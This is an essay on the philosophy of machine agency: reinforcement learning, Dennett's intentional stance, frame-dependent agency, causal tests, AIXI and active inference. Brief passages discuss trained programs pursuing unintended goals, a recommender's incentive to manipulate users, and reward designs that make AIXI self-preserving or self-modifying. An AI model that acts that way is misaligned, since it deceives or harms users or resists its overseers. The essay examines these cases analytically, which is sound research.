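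He uses the test to argue that training by reward can produce more than habit. A dog that keeps leaving the food on the table as the temptation grows has some commitment, though usually a weak one. GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if the user insisted, whereas GPT-4 held to 6, which he takes as a sign of a limited commitment to getting arithmetic right. This example is weaker than the one about the dog because it compares two different models, and GPT-4 may just have had more training against giving in.

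In the cellar example, the tester could fit a pump with half the power. The float switch would still start the pump at the same water level, and the floor would flood. The learning program, if it could choose when to start the pump, would fail a few times and then start it earlier. But the test can't show whose goal the dry floor is, because the tester decides which goal to test for. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched its own bread, ordered more when it ran out and still made toast when unplugged.

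### Whether the reward is the designer's goal

Critics say that the goal belongs to whoever wrote the reward function, which determines how much reward each outcome earns. The engineer decided that the program would lose 10 points for a flood and 1 for each hour of pumping. The program learned to lose fewer points, but it did not set the penalties.

Defenders reply that people did not choose their goals either. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, says that the reward function must be specified beforehand, "either by the designer or by 'biology'". He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may take grapes by accident or through ignorance, but otherwise it will take the cheese. It cannot learn to prefer grapes, because its learning uses the reward function to measure success. A second reward function could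 revise the first, but it too would have to be specified beforehand.

Sripada still calls such systems agents, but he concludes that they are not truly morally responsible for what they do. He thinks the same is true of people if they are reinforcement learners, and he leaves open whether they are. If he is right about the structure of these agents, we can't conclude that a program has no goals of its own just because its reward came from outside.

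Upbringing also plays a part in his account. A child starts with an inborn liking for his father's company and for displays of athletic skill, and becomes attached to the Detroit Lions. The attachment to the team is not itself inborn, but the earlier likings made it possible.

In the comparison with evolution, natural selection corresponds to the engineer who writes the reward function, and the animal's own learning corresponds to the program's. Selection doesn't itself reward an animal during its life, but it left animals with mechanisms that do, such as pleasure in sweet tastes. An animal that likes sweetness may drink saccharin, which doesn't feed it. We would say that the animal wants something sweet, whatever benefit sweetness brought its ancestors.

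Trained programs can similarly diverge from their designers' aims. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported on a program they had trained to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Nobody had wanted this, so it is hard to call running to the right the designers' goal. The program's own goal is also hard to identify. On Butlin's account, it was probably the reward, since that is what the learning promoted, and the program failed to reach it when it ran past the coin, as a moth fails to reach its goal when it circles a lamp.

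Unlike a designer, natural selection has no purposes, so if finding sugar is anyone's goal, it is the bacterium's. A dry cellar, by contrast, could be the householder's goal alone. But breeders wanted border collies to herd, and the drive to herd is still the collies' own.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, objects to reward itself. To train a language model on human preferences, engineers must combine goals such as accuracy, politeness and safety into one number, so a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. Sarma argues that an agent must be able to treat some things as off limits and stop. For example, a human pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict each other, while an autopilot goes on optimising. But natural selection also uses a single measure, roughly the number of descendants, and it produced humans who can stop in this way. The objection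 also conflates training with use. A trained model doesn't normally calculate any reward while it writes, and experiments are needed to find out whether its parameters contain something that works like a refusal.

### What the program loses when it fails

If the householder decides that she wants a cistern but leaves the reward function alone, the learning program goes on pumping. If she blocks one outlet, it will learn to use another if there is one. Unlike the float switch, it corrects its own behaviour by a standard that no longer matches hers. This is a good reason to say that the standard has become part of the program.

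But she can also rewrite the reward function so that deep water earns points. After enough experience, the program will keep the cellar full of water, and there will be no remaining standard by which this is a failure. Chocolate would still poison a dog that had been trained to love it, so the dog has interests that its training didn't create. The program seems to have no such interests.

The loss of 10 points doesn't supply such an interest. Suppose the engineer adds 10 points to the reward at both steps of every evening. A flood after waiting now earns 10 points in total instead of losing 10, and pumping earns 19 instead of losing 1. Pumping is still better by 9 points, so the best policy is the same. The rewards matter only relative to each other, and nothing in them makes a flood bad for the program. But a starving dog is badly off even if every alternative was worse. The dog also suffers,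 and reinforcement learning alone gives us no reason to think the program does.

How much this matters depends on what step 2 requires. If a goal must belong to a system that can fare well or badly, the program's reward isn't enough, and the parallel with evolution doesn't help, because evolution produced creatures with something to lose. The program does have a goal if a goal only has to be a standard by which a system corrects what it does, which is all Butlin's account needs. Although that account wouldn't give anyone a reason to feel sorry for the program after a flood, it would explain why the program pumps early and what counts as a mistake by the program's own standard.

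### Text prediction and later training

A language model trained only to predict text would meet Dretske's conditions for the same reason AlexNet does. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its predictions during training never affect what text comes next. When the model is in use, the words it produces become part of its input, so it could in principle choose some words to make later ones possible, but its training never favoured a word for that reason.

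Dung disagrees to some extent. He thinks the best way to predict a large text predictor's behavior is to attribute to it the goal of accurate prediction, though he denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of correct sums, since there is no state that it keeps seeking out. It isn't obvious that the text predictor keeps seeking out a state either. If its goal were accurate predictions over a whole conversation, it could write "ha ha ha" for pages, which would make each next word easy to guess. Prediction training doesn't encourage this, because it never scores a prediction by how easy it makes the next one. Dung also thinks a model without additions such as tools lacks autonomy and efficacy, since it waits for a prompt and only produces text.

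Later training on the consequences of outputs can meet Butlin's conditions, depending on how it works. Suppose people rate single answers to unrelated questions. If we treat each answer as one action, the training resembles the slot machines, because no answer affects the next question. If we treat each word as an action, earlier words change the situation in which the model chooses later ones, and the final rating can make those earlier choices more or less likely in future. Developers now also reward models for reaching a correct result after pages of written working. A step can then become more likely because of the later steps it makes possible, although the model responds mostly to its own text.

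Training with tools is a clearer case. A search query gets no reward itself, but it returns a page the model needs for a later step, and reward at the end of the task makes such queries more likely. On Butlin's account, a model trained this way is an agent and remains one after its developers freeze its parameters.

Butlin thinks text prediction might still supply an important part of an agent. A model that had learned from human dialogue could predict how a user would respond to each thing it might say. If it also had a way to rate the conversations that would follow, it could choose its words for their effects. The river forecaster couldn't do the same for the cellar, because nobody was running a pump in its twenty years of records, whereas records of conversation are full of people responding to each other.

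## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Butlin looks for agency in how a system learned, and Jaeger in how an organism keeps itself alive. Daniel Dennett thought we could recognise goals without knowing either. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them.

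Dennett described three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use a thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we ask what the thing would believe in its situation and what it would sensibly do to get what it wants. Any decent chess player can use this stance to guess that a chess program will move its queen out of danger, although nobody could work out the move from the voltages in the computer's chips.

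Describing a system as having beliefs and desires would mean little if it worked equally well for everything. Dennett considered a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description fits, but we don't need it to predict that a piece of furniture will stay put.

The float switch in the cellar is only a slightly better candidate. If we say that it wants a dry cellar, we can predict that it will pump when the water rises, but we can already predict that from its design. When the two predictions differ, the design stance gives the correct one. If a rag jams the float, something that wanted a dry cellar would look for another way to start the pump, but the switch does nothing. The learning program is a better candidate. If the householder blocks one of its two outlets, we can predict, without knowing anything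 about its estimates, that it will come to use the other. Dennett allowed even a thermostat a few crude beliefs and thought it differed from us only in degree.

A supporter of the self-maintenance view will object that Dennett has explained when it is useful to talk about goals, not which things have them. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order, but would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett thought they would be missing something real that can be seen only from the intentional stance.

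### A thermostat and four choices

Abel, who also led the earlier criticism of the dogmas of reinforcement learning, goes further with Barreto and colleagues in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They add adaptivity to the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity, and argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame, and their main example is a thermostat.

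One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the box on the wall, the heater belongs to the environment and the box sends it signals. If we include the heater, the system puts out heat. If we include the resident who turns the dial, the system sets its own target. The physicist Niels Bohr made a similar point about a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, the boundary could take in the random number generator and the whole neural network, or just the network's last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that moving the boundary can change which policy is best. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the objection that moving the boundary only changes which system we are asking about, but their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

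Another choice is where an action starts. A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. With a thermostat, we could say that it turned on the heater, or that cold air bent a metal strip and closed a circuit. The paper relies here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), whose causal test can find an agent when a system is described with one set of variables and none when it is described with another.

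Goals are the hardest case, because we can describe anything as if it had one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a system's reward function from its behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, a thermostat that heats a cold room and one that cools it both get a total of zero. Neither could have done better, so both behaved optimally. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour.

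Ruling out a goal that always awards zero points doesn't help much, since we could award one point for whatever the system did and nothing for anything else. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simple explanations isn't enough either. We can describe the thermostat as perfectly good at keeping the room at 20 degrees or as perfectly bad at keeping it away from 20 degrees, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Researchers have to add another assumption, which Abel and colleagues count as part of the frame.

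This result weakens Dennett's view less than it might seem to. Zero reward fits every behaviour, so we can't use it to predict what a system will do. By contrast, someone who thinks a working thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees can predict that it will run the heater for longer when a window is open. Abel and colleagues accept that many people sort meaningful goals from meaningless ones by their usefulness, but reply that usefulness is a standard we bring from outside.

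The remaining choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat always follows the same rule, to heat the room whenever it is below 20 degrees, but its output changes with the temperature. It therefore adapts if a change of output is enough, but not if adapting requires a new rule. Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that we should ask what. A language model with fixed parameters raises the same difficulty, because its output varies with the prompt while the function that produces it stays the same.

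### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose roughly this test for agency, that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would. But the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it gets where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with this probability:

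0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Going left finds it with a probability of 0.3. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice, again with a probability of 0.7. If the mouse switches to going left after learning about the ice, then it had been going right because of where that led.

The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal by removing causal links. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best option and can learn about every change.

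A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go on switching it on in a cold room. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The machines in the cellar come out similarly if someone reconnects the pump so that it pours water in:

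| System | What it does with the reversed pump | Agent by this test? |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch | Keeps switching it on | No |
| Float switch and its designer | The designer would have wired it differently | Yes |
| Learning program, still learning | Floods the cellar a few times, then leaves it off | Yes |
| Learning program, after learning has stopped | Keeps switching it on | No |

Butlin would still count the program that has stopped learning as an agent, but the causal test comes closer to answering the householder's question.

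People pass the test easily because we can tell them what has changed, but we can also tell a language model. If a user explains that a tool's "delete" command now saves files, a good model will use the command differently, although its parameters stay the same. Its policy is unchanged if we mean the function from all possible texts to the next word, but it has changed if we mean what the model does when a task requires saving a file. We could equally describe a person as a fixed function from everything she has experienced to what she does next.

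Whether the river forecaster counts as an agent depends on which variables we include. If we include only the upstream readings, the printed forecast and the level at the bridge, the forecast affects neither of the other two, so there are no effects to change and the forecaster fails the test. Suppose we also include the score that the engineers give each forecast during training. If they start to penalise low forecasts nine times as heavily as high ones, training will produce higher forecasts. The forecaster and its training process together then pass the test, with a good score as their goal. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a similar program called a critic, which gives another program an estimate of the reward to expect from each action and is penalised by the square of its error.

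Sutton could fairly object that a score sheet is not the river, but the test can't determine which effects ought to matter, because we have to list the variables before running it. The list also affects what the goal appears to be. If we include the sump but leave out the floor, the learning program's goal seems to be an empty sump. If we leave out the program's signal to the pump, the pump seems to be making the decision.

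These omissions can have practical consequences. An earlier analysis concluded that a content recommender had no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions, because it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of each user. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such models to the behaviour of past users, so the way recommendations change people affects what the system recommends. The original diagram didn't show this influence. Their own method also makes mistakes, such as merging a person and a robot into one agent when they share a goal.

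### What stays the same in every frame

If Abel and colleagues are right, we can't say whether a system is an agent without choosing a reference frame, just as we can't say how fast a barge is moving without one. A barge drifting down a river is moving relative to a bridge but not relative to the water.

They would therefore have to reject Jonas's regress argument, on which some observers must mark themselves off from their surroundings without anyone's help. On their view, an observer's own boundary also depends on a frame. They could reply that nobody has to produce a frame before it can apply. The barge has a certain speed relative to the water even if nobody measures it, so there is no chain of observers that has to end somewhere. This answers the regress well, but it doesn't show that a dog's boundary is as arbitrary as a clock's, and Jonas's view is appealing mostly because the dog's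 boundary is so much harder to redraw.

The premises are also weaker than the conclusion. Abel and colleagues conclude that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, but they claim only that different frames give different answers about the source of action in some cases and about adaptivity for many systems. People already argue about whether a thermostat is an agent. A woman crossing a road is an agent on almost any frame that someone would seriously propose, so the choice of frame makes little difference in her case.

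Some of what a measurement reveals doesn't depend on the convention it uses. If the zero mark on the gauge at the town bridge had been put a metre higher, a reading of 340 centimetres would have been 240. But if the river rose by 40 centimetres last night, it did so wherever the mark is. The causal test also produces facts of this kind. When the pump is reversed, the learning program changes what it does and the float switch doesn't. A frame that leaves out the pump can't express this difference, but no frame makes it false. People who disagree about whether to call the program an agent can still agree that this difference exists.

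Abel and colleagues do not yet have rules for agency comparable to the exact ones physicists use to convert a speed from one frame to another. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard.

McGann argues in *Situated Agency* that the choice between descriptions isn't arbitrary just because several are available. Someone may have several intentions and a social role or two at once, and no single description will cover everything she does. But the norms in her situation limit which accounts of her behaviour make sense. McGann offers this as an alternative to Dennett, whom he reads as making agency a matter of convenience. That reading is a little unfair to Dennett, given his stockbroker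 story, and the two are probably closer than McGann suggests.

Which frame explains the most depends partly on the question. An electrician repairing a dead controller needs a circuit diagram, because she can't work out which relay has burned out from the goal of keeping the cellar dry. The householder, who wants to know what the learning program will do about a blocked outlet, is better off thinking about its goal. It is hard to think of a question about the lectern that assigning it goals would help answer.

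### An agent that stands outside its world

An observer draws the boundary in all these cases. A system that plans may also need to draw its own boundary, because it has to work out what its actions could affect, including itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies agents that are physical parts of the world they model, and uses two characters to explain the difficulty.

Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is too small to model all of it in detail. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else, so things in the world can change how she thinks. Even her choices are hard to describe, because whatever she does is one more fact about the world.

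AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is like Alexei. At each step k it chooses an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, and so on until a last step m. It chooses by this formula:

a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions with exactly those observations and rewards. Each program is a guess about how the world works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, so a program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13. AIXI uses these weights to work out which action leads to the most reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

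No computer could run AIXI, because running it would require working out what every possible program will output, including programs that never finish. But AIXI considers only computable worlds, so none of them can contain AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the usual theoretical results therefore no longer apply when there are two such agents, because the first doesn't consider any world that contains the second.

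Suppose AIXI somehow ran on a computer and controlled an arm that could drop an anvil on it. Its candidate worlds could contain anvils, and even a computer under the anvil, but none would contain the calculation that chooses AIXI's actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say that, from AIXI's perspective, its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI would therefore evaluate dropping the anvil as if it would still choose the best action at every step afterwards.

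More information about the hardware wouldn't solve this. *The Problem with AIXI* imagines giving AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, a scanner that reports the states of the machine's transistors. AIXItl could learn in detail how its circuits respond to its surroundings, but the essay argues that it still wouldn't recognise what severe damage to them would mean. The scanner's reports are just more observations, and so is the sight of an identical machine being crushed, which doesn't interrupt AIXItl's own inputs.

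Defenders of AIXI reply that no learner can find out from experience that something will kill it. They add that many dangers give some warning, so a machine that loses reward as it gets hot will learn to keep away from fires. Both points are fair, but people can infer what a falling anvil would do to them without experiencing it, because they know that their thinking depends on their brains. AIXI cannot make this inference because it has no way to represent that its own computation depends on a physical machine.

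AIXI can represent its inputs coming to an end, because a candidate program may stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter treat the probability of this as the agent's estimate that it will die, and count death as a state that earns no reward. But AIXI can't represent an anvil that wrecks half its chips and leaves it choosing badly with the rest. It can't represent improvements to itself either. The wiki entry *anvil problem* points out that an AI may well want to alter its own workings, which requires a model of itself that AIXI lacks.

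Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, its predictions can fail even in a world where each observation just repeats the last action. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. A standard correction, which makes the probabilities add up to one, lets it learn any deterministic world. They prefer a version with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a paradox. The oracle lets the agent belong to the kind of world it reasons about, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

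### Whether a boundary can be wrong for the system itself

mattmacdermott distinguishes problems that an agent meets in pursuing its goals from problems that a modeller meets in describing a physical system as an agent. Deciding whether a thermostat includes its heater is a problem for the modeller. The anvil is a problem for AIXI, since no line that an observer draws will protect the computer.

A model can draw a line between an agent and its environment without making AIXI's mistake, which is to assume that only actions, observations and rewards can cross it. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. A frame lists an agent's options, the possible states of its environment, and the world that results from each combination. The agent is part of those worlds, so in one of them an anvil may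 have crushed it.

A much simpler machine can make a similar mistake. Suppose the learning program's circuit board lies on the cellar floor. A flood should subtract 10 points from the program's score, but the water destroys the board before the program can record the loss. The householder replaces the board and loads the saved estimates. If the program occasionally tries both options, it records 0 points for waiting and −1 for pumping. It learns to prefer waiting, and floods destroy one board after another. The same program would have recorded the floods and learned to pump if its board had been in the attic.

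If the program's goal is a dry floor, waiting is a mistake, caused by estimates that ignore where its board is. But if its goal is to receive as many points as possible that evening, waiting is correct, because it earns 0 points and pumping earns −1. Now suppose the engineer adds 10 points at each of the evening's two steps, which made no difference to the best policy when the board was safe. Waiting earns 10 points before the board is destroyed, while pumping earns 9 and then another 10, so the program will learn to pump if it tries both options often enough. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that the same kind of change can turn AIXI from suicidal to self-preserving.

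A boundary can therefore be wrong for the system itself, at least if the system relies on it in learning or planning. Anyone can check whether the program has a variable for its own board, and the answer doesn't depend on how they describe the program. But the boundary is wrong only relative to a goal, and in the cellar it was wrong under one plausible description of the goal but not under another. Abel and colleagues can accept this, because the choice of goal is part of their frame. They would find it harder to maintain that the boundary is still arbitrary once that goal is fixed.

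## Whether understanding has to be tested by acting

The learning program whose circuit board lay on the cellar floor never learned what would happen if it waited, because every flood destroyed the board first. Results can correct a model only if it receives them. Pezzulo and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, think animals get such results by acting, and that this is essential to developing genuine understanding.

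The argument starts from the claim that an animal stays alive by controlling what happens to it, so it needs a model that predicts how its own movements will change what it senses. Each movement tests that prediction. Generative AI systems learn to predict text or images they did nothing to produce, so they may predict very well without ever being tested in this way.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) ask whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair. The book might say that planing against the grain tears the wood. An apprentice who gets the direction wrong feels the plane catch, so she turns the board round and tries again. A reader who has misunderstood which way the grain runs can reread the sentence without discovering her mistake.

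Acting also helps animals distinguish their own effects from everything else. When you move your eyes, the room seems to stay still because your brain allows for the command it sent to the eye muscles, but if you press gently on the side of one eye, the room seems to jump. The 2025 article treats signals of this kind, called corollary discharge, as a first step towards a deep understanding of the world. But a system whose outputs change nothing has no effects of its own to distinguish, so it isn't clear what it loses by lacking these signals.

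The article also qualifies the word "essential". It accepts that agency may be unnecessary if the data are large and varied enough to cover everything relevant, and that recordings of sights, sounds and body positions might give a model a better grasp of force or temperature. For many purposes, it may not matter whether a robot that clears a house understands what it is doing. The authors' main concern is that a system that learns only from human records may never get beyond what people know and express. They don't think learning by acting requires a body, and give the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps by seeing how athletes perform afterwards.

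### How active inference works

The theory behind this argument is active inference, which treats perception, learning and action as parts of one process. It assumes that an organism has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce observations. If s is a hidden state and o is an observation, the model is:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

P(s) is how likely each state is beforehand, and P(o | s) is how likely each observation is in that state. The organism also works backwards from an observation to a best guess about its cause, written Q(s). Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, explain that it improves this guess by reducing a quantity called free energy:

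F = D_KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

The first term measures how far the guess is from the one that Bayes' theorem would give. The second, −ln P(o), is the surprise, which here means only how improbable the observation was, not a feeling. An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly, but free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low.

An organism can reduce the first term by changing its mind, but it can reduce the second, surprise, only by getting a different observation. *Active inference goes to school* gives the example of human body temperature, which is probably about 37°C. Someone whose temperature is falling can correctly conclude that she is cold, but she has to put on a coat to get back to the temperature her body "expects".

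Active inference describes preferences as expectations. This is an odd use of the word, since a hungry animal may want food while believing it probably won't find any. The theory therefore needs two sets of probabilities, one for what the animal believes will happen and one for what it prefers to observe. Critics once asked why an animal that avoids surprise wouldn't find a dark room and stay there. The usual answer is that an animal that expects to be fed would find an empty dark room more and more surprising.

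To choose between plans, the agent estimates the expected free energy of each:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here π is a plan, C stands for the agent's preferences, and E is an average over the observations the agent thinks the plan might bring. The first term is large if the plan will probably lead to observations the agent doesn't want. The second term subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, measured by how far the observations would shift its beliefs about the hidden state. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest total. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call the two things the agent seeks instrumental value (observations it prefers) and epistemic value (information).

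### A rat, two doors and a cue

Suppose a rat knows that food is behind one of two doors, with equal chances, and that it can try only one. A mark on the floor always points to the correct door, but the rat has to walk over to see it. Before it looks, its uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, and 0.69 nats make one bit.) Looking removes all of this uncertainty, so the cue provides 0.69 nats of information. If the mark were correct only three times in four, looking would leave 0.56 nats of uncertainty, and the cue would provide only 0.13.

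Suppose also that the rat looks just one step ahead, and that its preferences give a probability of 0.8 to seeing food at that step and 0.2 to seeing none. Not seeing food costs −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and seeing it costs 0.22. Opening a door leads to each half the time, which comes to 0.92 on average. Looking at the mark is certain to bring no food yet, which costs 1.61, but the information takes off 0.69, leaving 0.92 again. The two options are exactly equal. A weaker or stronger preference tips the balance:

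| Preferred probability of seeing food | Expected free energy of opening a door | Expected free energy of looking at the mark | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.51 | Look |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.61 | Open a door |

The rat with the strongest preference for food goes straight to a door and misses the food half the time. A rat that planned two steps ahead would do better, even without the information term in the formula, because looking first raises its chance of getting the food from one half to one. So an ordinary reward for food can also explain why an agent would seek information, if the agent plans far enough ahead.

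Opening a door also reveals where the food was, but the table assigns no value to that information. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, treat a similar maze this way, describing its hidden states so that only the cue provides information. If opening a door earned the same 0.69, all three rats would open one straight away. The rat's best choice therefore depends partly on which hidden states the modeller lists.

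For a passive system, the formula can't favour any output over another. The same readings will arrive from upstream whatever number the river forecaster prints, so every "plan" has the same expected free energy. The forecaster can adjust its model to fit the readings, but it can't seek out different ones. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit similarly thinks that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. He gives reasons why that loop may close, and developers have since partly closed it by connecting models to tools.

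When the rat walks over to the mark, it chooses what to observe without moving the food or intervening on anything else. Similarly, an astronomer can point her telescope at a different star but can't make one explode. Active inference counts choosing what to observe as acting, but Pezzulo's argument about testing models relies on intervention. Astronomers have learned a great deal about why stars explode without setting one off, though they depend on physics that other people tested in laboratories. This suggests that the tests behind someone's understanding can be done by other people, and on things other than the one she understands.

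### Where the preferences come from

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that the mathematics of free energy applies to far more than agents. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other by shaking it, and they may end up swinging in sync. We can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, because a pendulum can't change how it is connected to the other one. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions by their expected free energy, as the rat does.

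Even the rat's choice doesn't give it a goal of its own, since the person who set up the example chose the value of 0.8. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore think that active inference needs the enactive approach, which derives an agent's values from its need to maintain itself or its habits. Active inference would also give the enactive approach some mathematics. Ramstead and colleagues had argued that active inference is already enactive, because its models serve to control behaviour and are not internal pictures of the world. But the models' purpose doesn't explain why the agent prefers one outcome to another.

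Kiverstein and colleagues use a simulated bacterium, published by Tschantz, Seth and Buckley in 2020, to show how the combination might work. The bacterium tumbles for as long as it is learning something useful about the effects of tumbling, and swims straight ahead when it expects to find rising sugar. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that it can tell how well it is doing from the change in its free energy. But the bacterium was designed with a preference for sugar and a short list of possible actions. Kiverstein and colleagues admit that most active inference models so far have started from such a list, which avoids the question of how an agent works out which actions are worth considering. They expect an agent's habits to narrow the list, but leave the formal models to future research.

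Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that the two approaches can't be combined. The mathematics describes a system that returns to a characteristic set of states after a disturbance and, they say, soon stops being affected by its history. But organisms continue to be shaped by their history, and sometimes change into something quite different, as a caterpillar does. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances exploring with getting what it wants would keep reorganising itself and never settle into one pattern.

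Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems and found that an assumption needed to derive the free energy equations allows only symmetrical interactions between a system and its environment. But agency, on the enactive account, requires an asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the equations are idealisations, and that real systems can depart from them for a while and still fit them on average. Idealisations are often reasonable, as when physicists ignore air resistance because it makes little difference. But physicists can't ignore air resistance when they explain how a parachute works, and a model of agency can't ignore asymmetry if asymmetry is part of what makes something an agent.

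A simulation might also model self-maintenance without maintaining itself. The simulated bacterium takes in no sugar and can't starve, as Kiverstein and two colleagues acknowledge. One of them, Tom Froese, had gone further in a 2019 paper with Shigeru Taguchi. They argued that meaning can make no difference to what a simulated agent does, because its world is deterministic and earlier states settle everything that happens. But this argument would count equally against real bacteria if physics turned out to be deterministic.

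### Measuring agency with active inference

Wilson and colleagues hope to use active inference to measure agency in AI systems. They require an agent's actions to be based on its beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its model of the world, and to be explainable by what goes on inside it. Their measure is empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action could tell us about what it will observe next:

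Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the information that the action A carries about the next observation O. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; O) over all probabilities p(a) with which the agent could choose its actions. If each of n actions leads to different observations, empowerment is log₂ n bits.

In Wilson and colleagues' maze, one arm has cheese and the other an electric shock. Either arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and a cue shows which one does. At the start, going left and going right offer the same odds, so the animal effectively has two options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. An animal that enters an arm is stuck there, so every action leads to the same result and its empowerment is zero. After the animal sees the cue, all three options (left, right and the cue) have different, known results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3,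 or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these levels intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

Empowerment gives the same animal three different levels of agency in one short maze, so it seems to measure how much control a situation offers more than what kind of system is in it. It also depends on how the researchers sort observations. A standard software version of the maze distinguishes 24 observations, and empowerment there is already at its maximum before the animal moves, so Wilson and colleagues built a smaller version. They also point out that an animal that always wants cheese has no empowerment once its preferences are taken into account, because it will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese.

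The river forecaster scores zero on empowerment because its next readings don't depend on its outputs. The float switch would score one bit, the maximum for two actions, if running the pump and leaving it off always led to different sensor readings. This score uses the version of the measure based on the actual environment, since the switch has no beliefs. Wilson and colleagues could answer that the switch still isn't an agent because it has no desires either. In that case, we can use empowerment to determine whether a system is in an action loop, but we need something else to determine whether it has a goal.

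Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines agency as a balance between curiosity and empowerment. He proposes to measure a system by how closely the rewards that would explain its behaviour match those of an ideal agent. He concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". A more basic fault is that the formula adds empowerment to a total that the agent is supposed to minimise, although he says that agents seek more of it. His main evidence is a list of six goals that would be useful to almost any agent, such as acquiring resources, each of which he classes as curiosity, empowerment or both. He doesn't apply the measure to an actual AI system.

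### A mind with no senses

If something could think without ever having sensed or done anything, thought in general would not need to be tested by acting. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that such a thinker is possible. He argues against the claim that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense, and he says his arguments work equally well if the claim also includes the ability to move.

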